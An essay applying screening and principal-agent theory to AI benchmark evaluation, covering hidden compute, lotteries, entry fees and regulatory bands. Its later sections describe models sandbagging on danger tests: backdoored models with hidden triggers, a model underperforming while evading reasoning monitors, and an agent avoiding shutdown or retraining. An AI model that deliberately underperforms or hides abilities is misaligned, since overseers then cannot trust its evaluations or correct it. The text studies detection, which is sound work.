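Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, lists the normal, exponential, uniform and logistic distributions among those with log-concave densities, and the Pareto and Cauchy distributions among those without. The condition here applies to the log of the budget, so a Pareto distribution of budgets, with many small ones and a few enormous ones, is acceptable because its logarithm is exponential. This case is borderline because once a score is high enough that applicants of both skill levels could have produced it, the principal learns nothing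 more about the applicant's skill level from a still higher score.

Hidden effort may have several parts, such as compute and months of tuning. If these parts are independent and multiply together, and the log of each has a log-concave density, then the log of their product does too, a result reviewed in *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014). But pooling different groups of applicants, such as those with small budgets and those with large ones, can break log-concavity even if it holds within each group. Zou notes that combining two single-peaked densities with different peaks can produce a density with two peaks, which cannot be log-concave.

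Noise with a single peak does not guarantee that a higher score is better news either. Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, uses noise whose density falls to a third of its starting height and then stays flat until it ends. If the noise comes from inference budgets, larger budgets become rarer up to a point, beyond which all budgets up to the maximum are equally common on the log scale. A middling score then suggests high skill, because lower skill would require a larger, rarer budget to produce the same score. The highest score that every skill level can produce gives no information about skill, because all the budgets that could explain it are equally common. The middling score is therefore stronger evidence than this higher one that skill exceeds any given level.

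Something similar can happen if very large budgets are common enough. *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* (2025) summarises a 1973 result by Dawid that, when noise is sufficiently heavy-tailed, extreme observations return beliefs to the prior. A principal who saw a very high score would attribute it to a very large budget and learn little about the applicant.

Heinsalu also shows that such a complete reversal, where a lower score is better news at every level of skill, is impossible if skill can take any value in a range and the noise spans no more than that range. Expected skill may still dip as the score rises. A hundredfold difference in hidden budgets would meet the condition on noise only if skill also varied at least a hundredfold.

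All of this assumes that budgets are independent of skill. In the extreme case considered earlier, only the less skilled applicants have the large budget. At full budget, the skilled applicants all score 1.0 and the others 1.1, so the lower score always belongs to a more skilled applicant. A milder version of this could occur among AI systems if developers with weaker models spent more on benchmark runs to keep up.

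### A leaderboard that mixes budgets

Lagziel and Lehrer prove that if quality varies continuously and the noise takes only a few separate values, some principal who prefers higher quality would do better with a gap in the accepted scores than with any cutoff. AI evaluations often have this kind of clustering because they use a few fixed settings, such as low, medium and high reasoning effort.

A hypothetical leaderboard mixes default-budget and high-budget runs without labelling them. At the default budget, models average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 5. A high budget adds 20 points to any model's score, and one run in five uses it. The interpretation below assumes that default scores are normally distributed and that developers choose budgets independently of skill.

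| Score on the board | Chance of a high budget | Expected score at the default budget |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.5% | 54.9 |
| 60 | 20% | 56.0 |
| 65 | 93% | 46.4 |
| 70 | 99.9% | 50.0 |
| 75 | almost 100% | 55.0 |

A firm that wants an expected default score of at least 52 would accept scores from about 52 to 61, reject those from 62 to 71 and accept those above 72. The firm would therefore be rational to choose a model that scored 60 over one that scored 65.

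In this simple setup, expected skill dips over some range of scores whenever the gain from the high budget exceeds twice the standard deviation of default scores. The share of high-budget runs affects only where the dip occurs. If one run in a hundred used the high budget, the dip would be centred around 66 points, where few models score. Lagziel and Lehrer likewise find that rare errors are enough to cause reversals. They also find that a mostly accurate test can be especially prone to reversals, because occasional big errors can lift enough ordinary candidates to outnumber the few excellent ones at the top.

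Whether a higher score can imply lower skill in practice depends partly on how much extra compute raises scores. McFadyen and colleagues found that on some benchmarks scores keep rising well beyond the usual budgets, while on others they improve little. Suppose a high budget adds 12 points on average instead of 20. If every model gained the same amount, a dip would require a standard deviation of less than 6 points among the models, which seems too small for a leaderboard that covers several generations. A dip is easier to produce if some models gain much more than others. For example, suppose the gains are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard deviation among models is 6 points, and one run in five uses the high budget. A score 12 points above the default average would then imply skill about 6 points above average, while a score 18 points above it would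 imply skill only 3 points above average. These figures are illustrative, since they treat gains as unrelated to skill, whereas newer models often gain more.

A firm that acted on the dip would also give developers a reason to change their scores. Suppose a model scores 45 at the default budget and 65 at the high one. Its developer could lower the token limit until the model scored 60, and the firm would accept it. Once developers did this regularly, a score of 60 would no longer be favourable evidence about a model. The firm's reasoning is sound only while developers either don't know the rule or can't choose which run to submit.

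Labelling each run with its budget is a simpler solution. Within each budget, a higher score always means a better model, so the firm can require 52 points from default runs and 72 from high-budget ones. Lagziel and Lehrer compare their reversals to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

The same fix works in the four-applicant example with scores recorded at full budget. A school that knows the budgets can apply the cutoffs of 0.75 and 1.5 to the two groups separately, which selects perfectly when scores are exact. With the measurement error considered above, this still yields about 0.247, compared with 0.18 for the best falling rule without labels. The school no longer has to distinguish a score of 1.0 from one of 1.1, since those scores come from different groups.

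A useful label must give more than the token limit. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens increased average use only from 290 to 293 tokens and left accuracy at about 93%. A reader who deducted points for the higher limit would penalise the model for compute it hardly used. The paper recommends reporting the limit and actual use separately. Even with both figures, a reader would have to estimate how much of a high-budget score came from the extra compute. To avoid the need for that estimate, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets over a wide shared range.

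## How the size of the prize and the spread of budgets limit the lottery

In the four-applicant example, a 10% chance of rejection deters the less skilled applicant with the large budget only because Beyhaghi and colleagues set the value of admission at 1, barely more than the effort involved. If admission were worth ten times as much, the same applicant would accept a much higher chance of rejection.

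### A bigger prize

Let acceptance be worth V units of effort. An applicant who aims for a score q gets a payoff of V × y(q) − q/s, where y(q) is the chance of acceptance, so the effort is worthwhile only if y(q) is at least q/(s × V). At a score of 1.0, the less skilled applicant with the large budget stays away only if the chance of acceptance is below 0.909/V, which is 91% when V is 1, 9.1% when V is 10 and 0.91% when V is 100. A chance that low also means rejecting nearly all the skilled applicants who score 1.0.

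Dividing every payoff by V gives the original model with smaller budgets, so the best rule is still a slanted stair. Its slope is now 1/(1.1 × V), which leaves a few candidates to compare. The table shows the school's payoff from each, with a dash where the rule would need a downward jump.

| Rule | V = 1 | V = 10 | V = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 0.239 | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| Jump just above 0, certain acceptance at 1.0 | 0.232 | 0.068 | 0.052 |
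| Jump just above 0, certain acceptance at 2.0 | – | 0.075 | 0.053 |
| Jump just above 0.55, certain acceptance at 1.0 | 0.191 | 0.154 | 0.1504 |
| Jump just above 0.55, certain acceptance at 2.0 | – | 0.152 | 0.1502 |
| Jump just above 1.1, certain acceptance at 2.0 | – | 0.136 | 0.126 |
| Best cutoff | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The best rule at V = 10 is close to an ordinary cutoff. It accepts a score just above 0.55 with a probability of 96%, rising to 100% for a score of 1.0. The less skilled applicant with the large budget still applies, and the school gains only because this applicant settles for the 96% chance instead of making the effort to score higher.

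Under this rule, the school's payoff is 0.15 + 0.041/V. The rule becomes the best when V reaches about 2.9, and by then the payoff has fallen to 0.164. The lottery's advantage over the cutoff therefore shrinks by 84%, from 0.089 to 0.014, before the prize has tripled.

### When effort costs nothing

In the limiting case, applicants don't mind effort at all, and a lottery adds nothing. The proof is short. Each applicant takes the best chance of acceptance available at any score within reach. By the monotonicity lemma, the school can limit itself to rules under which a higher score never lowers that chance, so the best chance is always the one at the applicant's attainable score. If group i makes up a share p_i of the applicants and has skill s_i and attainable score a_i, the school's payoff is the sum over all groups of

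p_i × (s_i − τ) × y(a_i).

The school's payoff is linear in the acceptance probabilities, because the rule no longer affects how hard anyone works. Any non-decreasing rule is also a mixture of cutoffs. To carry it out, the school could draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and accept every score whose acceptance probability is at least u. Since the acceptance probability never falls as the score rises, each u gives a cutoff. The lottery's payoff is the average of the payoffs from these cutoffs, so at least one of them does at least as well as the lottery.

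For example, suppose the school accepts scores from 1.0 to 1.1 half the time and always accepts higher scores. This lottery is an even mixture of a cutoff at 1.0, which yields 0.15, and a cutoff just above 1.1, which yields 0.125, so it yields their average, 0.1375.

The proof works for any number of skill levels and budgets, unlike the theorem about slanted stairs. It also limits what a lottery can achieve when effort is cheap but not free. An applicant with budget b can save at most b in effort by settling for a lower score, and so never gives up more than b/V in the chance of acceptance. The school benefits only when unwanted applicants settle for less. In the four-applicant example, that benefit is at most

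(0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1)/(4 × V) = 0.15/V.

At V = 100, no rule of any kind can beat the best cutoff by more than 0.0015.

### What a high-budget run costs

Inference compute is cheap compared with what a developer can earn from a successful model. In its March 2026 post on cyber tasks, AISI reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns cost less than $1 on easier tasks and up to $20 on most hard ones, and a few approached $100. Repeated runs make an evaluation expensive. With 100 tasks and ten runs of each, it would cost $10,000 at $10 a run and $100,000 at $100 a run.

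Suppose a developer pays for its own runs, needs $100,000 of compute to get a weak model past the mark, and would make $100 million in profit if the model were accepted. The developer will not apply only if the chance of acceptance is below 0.1%. A better model might pass the same mark with $55,000 of compute, roughly the ratio between the skilled and less skilled applicants in the example. Its developer would still apply if the chance were slightly below 0.1%, but the evaluator would reject the model at least 999 times in 1,000.

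Weak models can also succeed through repeated attempts. Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 a run, a model that solves a task once in 100 attempts costs $1,000 per success. That is expensive for daily use but trivial for a developer with $100 million at stake.

AISI and Irregular ran these tests themselves. When the evaluator pays for the compute, the developer's cost is zero, so the proof above applies directly and the lottery deters no one if the chance of acceptance is above zero.

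A lottery can help when effort is expensive relative to the prize. A small vendor might spend $100,000 on benchmark runs to win a contract that brings in $200,000. If the other numbers in the example are unchanged, V is 2 and the best lottery yields 0.182, compared with 0.15 for the cutoff. Hidden preparation can also cost far more than the test. If full effort meant spending $20 million to tune a model for the benchmark and the prize were $100 million, V would be 5 and the best lottery would yield 0.158.

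The cost of training the model doesn't count here, because the developer has already paid it when deciding whether to enter. Developers who knew about the lottery before training would take that cost into account, but then poor odds would also discourage them from building good models.

### Charging for entry

If testing is too cheap to deter anyone, the principal could make it more expensive. Researchers have studied this option in drug approval, where a company has to pay for a clinical trial before it can sell a drug. Tetenov (2016), as summarised in *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026), ties the approval standard to the cost of the experiment and the benefit of approval in order to discourage bad proposals.

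Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*. A company can pay $10 million for a trial that an ineffective drug passes 5% of the time and an effective drug passes 80% of the time. If approval brings in $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million and doesn't run the trial. If approval brings in $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million and runs the trial. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective. In general, a trial that costs C deters the makers of ineffective drugs if the chance of a false approval is at most C/R, where R is the profit from approval. In the billion-dollar case, that limit is 1%.

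A fixed standard therefore stops deterring once the prize is large enough. Bates and colleagues estimate a company's expected profit from testing a placebo under a simplified version of the US rules, which requires two successful trials. They assume that the trials cost $50 million in total and that a placebo passes both 0.0625% of the time. The company would expect to lose $44 million if approval were worth $10 billion, but to gain $13 million if it were worth $100 billion.

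Chance is much more useful in a clinical trial than in a lottery, because an effective drug is 16 times as likely to pass as an ineffective one, while a lottery gives the same odds to everyone with the same score. Any entry cost between 5% and 80% of the prize will separate the two kinds of drug. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI providers, who pay a fee to enter the market.

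Hidden compute narrows the range of fees that work. If a weak model run with 100 times the usual tokens passes 70% of the time, the fee has to exceed 70% of the prize. Bates and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that nothing the company does in secret affects the trial's result.

In the four-applicant example, the range is narrower still, because the less skilled applicant with the large budget is certain to reach a cutoff of 1.0. A flat entry fee separates that applicant from the skilled ones only if it lies between V − 0.909 and V − 0.5. With a fee in this range, the school selects perfectly and gets 0.25, more than any lottery can offer. But if a unit of effort costs $100,000 and acceptance is worth $100 million, the fee must be between $99.91 million and $99.95 million. The evaluator would have to know the developer's expected profit to within about $41,000, and the fee would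 take nearly all of it.

Charging for compute by the token leaves more room for error. If a full-budget run cost the developer between 1.1 and 2 times the prize, less skilled applicants would stay away and skilled ones would still enter, since they need only half of a full budget. For a $100 million prize, the charge would be between $110 million and $200 million. However, an evaluator who can bill for tokens can also count them and give every model the same limit, which would be far cheaper for everyone and, like charging by the token, would not involve a lottery.

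High entry costs also exclude good products with small markets. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models companies that choose how large a trial to run, at a fixed cost plus a cost per patient. The paper shows that the makers of less effective drugs drop out first as the standard gets stricter. A strict enough standard also keeps out drugs that are better than existing treatments, especially when revenue is low relative to costs, as with drugs for rare diseases. The same would happen with AI. A fee slightly above $50 million deters a developer with a 5% chance of winning $1 billion. It also deters a small developer whose good model has an 80% chance of passing and would earn $60 million if it passed, since the expected revenue is $48 million.

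A refund would help the small developer. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) studies a regulator that reimburses part of a company's testing costs if it approves the product. An evaluator could similarly take a deposit and return it if the model passes. With a deposit of $53 million, the developer with the 5% chance would expect to lose slightly, while the small developer would expect to gain about $37 million. But if hidden compute raised the weak model's chance of passing to 70%, the deposit would have to exceed $2.3 billion to deter its developer.

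A single fee deters less if the developer can keep testing until the results look good. A model that passes 5% of the time has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 independent attempts. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, design contracts that deter weak entrants even when they choose when to stop testing. The principal keeps a running measure of the evidence, built so that an ineffective product has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching level a. A payment of r at that level therefore costs the principal at most r/a in expectation when the product is ineffective. With an entry cost of $10 million, the principal could pay $100 million when the evidence reaches 20 and another $500 million when it reaches 100. An ineffective product would earn at most $5 million on average from each payment, so the two together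 would at most cover the entry cost. These contracts address retries that the principal can see, but not compute that a developer uses in secret.

### When budgets are far apart

A wide spread of budgets leaves the lottery with little advantage over a cutoff, even when effort is burdensome. Suppose acceptance is worth 1 again, but the small budget in the four-applicant example is 0.001 instead of 0.5. The skilled applicant with that budget can score only 0.002, which anyone with a larger budget can match with almost no work. To deter the less skilled applicant from aiming for that score, the school would have to lower the chance of acceptance at that score to about 0.2%. The best lottery yields 0.1501 and the best cutoff 0.15. A large prize causes the same problem, because in both cases the highest score a skilled applicant with a small budget can reach takes very little effort compared with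 what acceptance is worth.

Qian and Yu prove a more general result in their study of hiring from credentials and inflatable reports. The employer fills a fixed share of positions and uses the report to judge x, the part of an applicant's quality that credentials don't show. A report at or below x is free. A higher report, r, costs

c((r − x)/θ),

where c is a cost function that rises ever more steeply and θ is the applicant's hidden ability to manipulate reports. Qian and Yu assume that, among applicants with the same credentials, manipulation ability is unrelated to quality. They prove that as this ability becomes more widely dispersed, the benefit of using reports shrinks to zero under every possible rule, lotteries included. The employer might as well choose on credentials alone.

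The reason is that bad applicants can copy good ones. Suppose two applicants have the same credentials, and the worse one is better at manipulation. Qian and Yu show that the better applicant's chance of admission can exceed the other's by at most c(d/g), where c is the cost function, d is the difference in quality and g is the difference in manipulation ability. If the gap were any larger, the worse applicant would gain by submitting the better one's report. With c(u) = u², a quality difference of 1 and an ability difference of 10, the gap is at most one percentage point. As manipulation ability spreads out, differences in ability grow without limit while differences in quality stay the same, so good and bad applicants have nearly the same average chance of admission.

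This effect does not arise just because everyone gets better at manipulation. If abilities are spread evenly between k and k + 1, a higher k makes it easier for every applicant to inflate a report but does not change the differences in ability between applicants. If abilities are spread evenly between 1 and k + 1, those differences grow with k and the result applies.

Qian and Yu also describe a two-track rule that captures most of the remaining benefit of using reports. The employer admits applicants with strong credentials without a report. Some applicants who fall short can get in by submitting a sufficiently high report, and the employer slightly raises the credential threshold for direct admission to make room for them. The required report is so high that even an applicant with the greatest possible manipulation ability needs a certain level of quality for submitting it to be worthwhile,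 and applicants with less ability need higher quality. Under some further conditions, the rule's benefit is inversely proportional to the spread of manipulation ability when that spread is large.

That benefit can be tiny. In one of Qian and Yu's examples, hidden quality counts four times as much as credentials, and the employer hires half the applicants. Hiring on credentials alone yields 1.375, while an employer who could see hidden quality would get about 1.76. The two-track rule adds roughly 0.0098 divided by the spread, so with a spread of 10 it recovers about a quarter of one percent of the difference. For some cost functions, the report-based track does better if it includes a lottery. In a variant of the example, offering a 16% chance of admission for a less demanding report increases the benefit by about 3.6%, which hardly matters for a benefit this small.

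Requiring reports can also be wasteful. Qian and Yu construct a case where an employer hires the same people it would have hired on credentials alone, yet applicants spend almost the full value of the job on their reports. The employer has no reason to stop this, since it doesn't bear the cost.

### Token budgets that differ a thousandfold

Qian and Yu's applicants face no hard limit on effort. Any of them could submit any report, but at different costs. In the school model, each unit of effort costs everyone the same, but nobody can exceed their budget. Very large budgets are therefore less harmful in the school model as long as effort is costly. Nobody spends more than 1 on a place worth 1, so a score above 1.1 still proves that an applicant is skilled, even if some budgets are in the thousands.

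That protection disappears when effort is free. Suppose the two skill levels are still 1.1 and 2, but budgets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling is equally common. If the largest budget is ten times the smallest, the best rule yields 0.102. If it is a thousand times the smallest, the best rule yields 0.067, hardly more than the 0.05 from accepting everyone. No lottery can improve on these figures, because effort is free. Multiplying every budget by a thousand would not change them, since the principal could raise the cutoff by the same factor.

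Published AI evaluations already use different budgets. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that the usual limits on SWE-Bench Pro alone range from about 473,000 to 16 million tokens, a factor of 34. A developer's private run could easily differ from a default setting by much more. But the school model exaggerates the effect on scores, because it assumes that ten times the effort produces ten times the score. With real models, the gain depends on the benchmark. At the rate McFadyen and colleagues measured on FrontierMath, a thousandfold increase in budget would add about 35 points if the trend continued that far. At the HealthBench rate, it would add less than half a point, which an evaluator could ignore.

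Where more compute does raise scores, Qian and Yu's result suggests relying on evidence that developers can't inflate, such as the evaluator's own run at a common token limit. A model that narrowly fails that run could still be accepted if it scored very high in the developer's private run. However, their result may be too pessimistic for AI because it assumes that developers' ability to manipulate scores is unrelated to the quality of their models. If the developers with the most compute also tend to have the best models, a high score is still some evidence of skill, even when the number of tokens used is unknown.

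## What changes when the test looks for dangerous capability

A school wants skilled applicants, but the evaluator in a danger test wants to hold back systems that are too skilled at, say, breaking into computer networks. A system's skill limits how high it can score with a given compute budget, but a strong system can always score as low as a weak one. If the evaluator approves systems with low scores, dangerous systems can therefore pass by underperforming.

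### Why a low score proves so little

In the school model, a system with skill s and effort budget b can produce any score from zero to s × b. Let y(q) be the chance of approval at score q under some rule, which may be random. If the system loses nothing by scoring low, its chance of approval is the highest value of y(q) in that range. A more capable system with the same budget can produce every score the weaker one can, and higher ones, so its highest value is at least as large. So no rule based on scores alone can give the more capable system a smaller chance of approval.

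This also applies to a rule based on whole compute curves if the stronger system can outscore the weaker one at every budget, because the stronger system can then match the weaker one's curve point by point. The effort needed to score well doesn't help the evaluator either, because the more capable system needs less of it for any given score. A lottery that discourages effort therefore deters the safer system first.

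Suppose all four systems in the four-applicant example have a budget of 1, and approving a system with skill s is worth 1.5 − s, which is 0.4 for a skill of 1.1 and −0.5 for a skill of 2. At full effort the systems score 1.1 or 2, and an evaluator who approves only scores below 1.5 gets an average payoff of (0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.2. If the systems can hold back, those with a skill of 2 also score 1.1. Approving that score then means approving all four systems, for an average payoff of −0.05, so the evaluator does better by rejecting them all and getting zero.

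No rule does better than approving every system if the average one is worth having and rejecting every system if it isn't, and neither decision requires a test. The chance of approval never falls as skill rises, so the approved systems are on average at least as capable as the whole pool. Because the capability is dangerous, they are on average worth no more than the pool.

The result compares systems with equal budgets. If only the less skilled applicants have the large budget, as in the extreme case considered earlier, no others can score 1.1, and a rule that approved only systems with that score would select the safer ones. The rule would stop working as soon as the dangerous systems got more compute.

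### The developer and the model

Either the developer or the model might keep a score low. A developer eager to release a model could test it with too few tokens, run it with poor supporting software, or train it to fail. An evaluator can prevent the first two by running the test itself and supplying the compute.

A model might underperform without its developer's knowledge, for example because it learned in training that high scores lead to restrictions. More compute doesn't solve this, since a model given a hundred times as many tokens can still submit a wrong answer. Fines and entry fees affect the model only indirectly, by giving the developer a reason to look harder. Underperformance can also be accidental. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer who tries to remove a dangerous ability with a shallow method may only hide it.

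Some current models can deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model could do this in tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring of its written reasoning. That is evidence of ability, not inclination, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security restrictions. Scoring low on purpose is also not always easy for a model. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models working on coding tasks stated an intention to underperform but then wrote correct code.

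### An experiment in catching models that hold back

Taylor and colleagues at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a contest in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, performed worse unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger, which let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability. Oak's trigger was easy to overlook because it was just a tool description indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

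| Model | What the red team made | Blue team's first verdict | Verdict after training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | Benign (wrong) | Sandbagging (right) |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking tasks | Sandbagging (right) | Benign (wrong) |
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | Sandbagging (wrong) | Sandbagging (wrong) |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches language | Sandbagging (wrong) | Benign (right) |
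| Yew | Benign small model, padded to look larger | Sandbagging (wrong) | Sandbagging (wrong) |

In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It judged one model in five correctly and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy.

Cedar comes close to the perfect copy in the proof. The red team trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to reproduce the output probabilities of a related model with 8 billion. Its wrong answers therefore looked like a weak model's ordinary mistakes. Prompting was an unreliable way to recover the hidden ability. Cedar gained less from it than some benign models did, and even prompts unrelated to the task could raise benign models' scores.

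Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, did better. They gave Cedar high deception scores on many tasks. But they also responded to double negatives, and the red team had trained Baobab and Oak to use double negatives for that reason. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later evidence that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

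In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. It took a single transcript of a stronger model solving a task correctly, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and kept the best-scoring version. One demonstration per type of task raised Cedar above the level that its trigger unlocked. The blue team ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking tasks. When the researchers did so after the contest, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, compared with 13 from its trigger.

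The demonstration had to come from the right kind of task. Training Cedar on science questions also raised its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks barely affected its hacking score. Oak held back so selectively that the evaluator would have needed to suspect a hidden hacking ability in advance.

A large gain doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging, because benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, which is partly why the blue team kept suspecting it. At tic-tac-toe, most models became nearly perfect after one demonstration, because the computer opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves.

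An evaluator testing for danger often doesn't need that proof. They want to know what the model can do, and training removes both deliberate and accidental underperformance. In the example with a common budget of 1, training that restores full performance brings the evaluator's payoff back from zero to 0.2. Taylor and colleagues accordingly recommend this kind of training in the short term, even though they found detection unreliable.

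It may work less well on a model that decides for itself to hold back. The red team trained underperformance directly into its models, as a malicious developer might, and that habit may be easier to remove than a strategy the model reasons out. A strategic model could perform well during training and resume holding back elsewhere. But its reasoning might reveal that it is holding back, whereas Cedar didn't need to reason about sandbagging. Both sandbagging models came from the same original model, so the results might not hold for others.

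For open-ended research, a correct demonstration may not exist. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies models that hold back on safety work such as security reviews, where a human or a weaker model usually has to judge the answer. Reinforcement learning is one alternative, because it rewards good results without needing a demonstration. But it can reinforce only successes that occur during training, and *Exploration Hacking* (2026) warns that a model that avoids succeeding during training could mislead evaluators about its abilities.

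### Looking for sandbagging in the scores themselves

An evaluator who can't train a model can still check whether its answers form a plausible pattern. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker, so a model that misses easy questions while solving hard ones stands out. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies this method to models that researchers had prompted to underperform. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the check flagged at least 90% of runs in which models underperformed selectively, but only 35% of runs in which they underperformed throughout the test.

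Comparing 40 answers with the model's previously estimated ability caught 84% of the uniform cases, and the two checks together caught 94–97% of all sandbagging runs. But the comparison requires an earlier record, which a new model lacks and which is misleading if the model has always held back. Prompted sandbagging may also be unusually easy to spot. In a trial round, Taylor and colleagues' blue team did better against models that had learned from instructions to underperform than it later did against Cedar's imitation of a real weak model.

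Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, study an agent that plans its scores over a whole test. In their simulations, the agent faces 50 tasks and chooses one of five actions on each, every action having its own probabilities of producing a danger score from 0 to 90. If the running total reaches a limit, the evaluator shuts the agent down or retrains it. Otherwise the agent is free to act for a further period. The agent values high danger scores both during the test and afterwards, so it has to balance immediate reward against the risk of being shut down or retrained. Dyer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, its best strategy near the limit is to choose the action most likely to keep it below the limit, even if another action would earn a higher immediate reward.

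The statistical test calculates how probable the score sequence would be if the agent followed the best strategy, and how probable it would be if the agent always took the weakest action, which represents honest incompetence. The ratio of these probabilities determines the verdict.

With a limit of 500 points, the test separated the two almost perfectly, even when the agent expected 10²⁰⁰ rounds of freedom. This is partly because an agent with 100 points and four tasks left can add at most 360, so it can't reach 500 and has no reason to hold back. The weakest action scores above zero only 5% of the time, so a genuinely weak agent would score above zero on all four tasks about six times in a million. With a limit of 100, an agent could act as freely only on the last task, and only if it had no points. At that limit the test became almost useless, even when the agent expected a fairly short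 period of freedom.

The method requires the evaluator to know the agent's options, its goals and its beliefs about the limit and the period after release. It also assumes that the agent plays optimally and that incompetence takes a particular form. Above all, the agent must want high scores during the test itself. An agent that cared only about release could take the weakest action every time, and its scores would look the same as an incompetent agent's. Dyer and colleagues accept that an agent aware of their test might adapt to it. They suggest that detection would be easier if the agent didn't know how strict the limit was or how long it might be free after release.

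### Rejecting both weak and dangerous systems

A deployment rule may also need to reject systems that are too weak to be useful. Suppose a system with skill s brings benefits of 4s and harms of s², and costs 3 to run. Approving it is then worth 4s − s² − 3, which is −1.25 at a skill of 0.5, 1 at a skill of 2, and −1.25 at a skill of 3.5. The value is positive only between 1 and 3, so the evaluator should approve only systems with skill in that range.

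This rule is non-monotone in capability because harms eventually grow faster than benefits. It doesn't depend on screening theory, since an evaluator who could see skill directly would use it too. Enforcing it through scores is harder because systems may hold back. If the three skill levels are equally common, all budgets are 1 and no system holds back, approving scores between 1 and 3 gives a payoff of 1/3. If systems can hold back, the one with skill 3.5 can score 2 and be approved, which lowers the payoff to (1 − 1.25)/3, or about −0.08. The upper score limit then has no effect, as the monotonicity lemma implies.

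Separate tests for usefulness and danger make copying less attractive, because the same model has to do well on one and badly on the other. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments that compare a new model with an earlier one already considered safe, partly through general benchmarks that correlate with more specialised skills. To look safe in such a comparison, a model would have to score poorly on mathematics or science, and its developer would lose a selling point. But a model could still do well on everything except hacking. Oak did this, and its failures on hacking tasks looked suspicious, but the blue team couldn't rule out that it simply lacked the skill.

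### When a provider can mix two models

A provider can also fall within a band by combining a model that is too weak with one that is too strong. Singh and colleagues show why incentives can't prevent this. In their model, AI providers pay a fee to enter the market, and the regulator grants each one a licence whose value depends on its test results. The regulator wants only compliant providers to enter, so the licence's expected value must be more than the fee for compliant providers and no more than the fee for non-compliant ones.

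Singh and colleagues prove that the regulator can design such a scheme if and only if the evidence distributions it counts as non-compliant form a closed and convex set. An evidence distribution gives the probability of each possible test result. The set is *convex* if every random mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant. It is *closed* if every distribution that non-compliant ones can approach arbitrarily closely is also non-compliant.

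Convexity is needed because of averaging. If a provider uses each of two systems half the time, the expected value of its licence is the average of what the two would earn. If neither would earn more than the fee, the mixture can't either. A regulator therefore can't make entry worthwhile for the mixture while keeping both systems out, even if it considers the mixture compliant.

So no such scheme can enforce a band on the average score. Suppose a system must solve between 60% and 80% of tasks. One model solves 40% and another 90%, so neither complies. A provider that sends each task to one of them at random will solve 65% on average. If the licence pays one amount for a solved task and another for a failure, its expected value at 65% is halfway between its values at 40% and 90%. Licences that keep both models out must therefore also keep out the mixture and any single model that solves 65%.

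A longer test could reject the 40% and 90% models when each is used alone, if it paid only for totals inside the band. But the mixture would still pass, because its total looks like that of an honest 65% model. The mixture would also be a poor safety measure, since a user who submits the same task twice has a 75% chance of reaching the stronger model at least once.

As one fallback, Singh and colleagues suggest treating every mixture of non-compliant systems as non-compliant. If the requirement is a band of acceptable scores, this would exclude every system, because every score in the band lies between one that is too low and one that is too high. They also warn that requirements that work separately may fail together. Suppose a system must solve at least 60% of job tasks and at most 20% of hacking tasks. One model solves 40% of the job tasks and none of the hacking tasks, so it is too weak.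 Another solves 95% of the job tasks and 35% of the hacking tasks, so it is too dangerous. An even mixture of the two solves 67.5% and 17.5%, which meets both requirements.

The regulator could instead set a minimum for a single weighted score, such as the job score minus twice the hacking score. The two models would get 40 and 25, so a minimum of 45 would exclude both of them and all their mixtures. But a high job score could then offset a high hacking score. A model that solved every job task and 27% of hacking tasks would pass with 46.

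A plain ceiling on the hacking score satisfies the condition, because a mixture of two systems above the ceiling is also above it. But a provider could bring its score below the ceiling by mixing a dangerous model with a harmless one. Singh and colleagues would count that mixture as compliant, because they define compliance by the evidence a service produces, not by the models inside it.

### What developers do when a model crosses a threshold

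Developers' safety policies rarely treat dangerous capability as a reason to refuse deployment permanently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such policies and describes capability thresholds as points where a model would pose severe risks and need new safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some policies list the required safeguards in advance, while others call for a second risk assessment once safeguards are in place.

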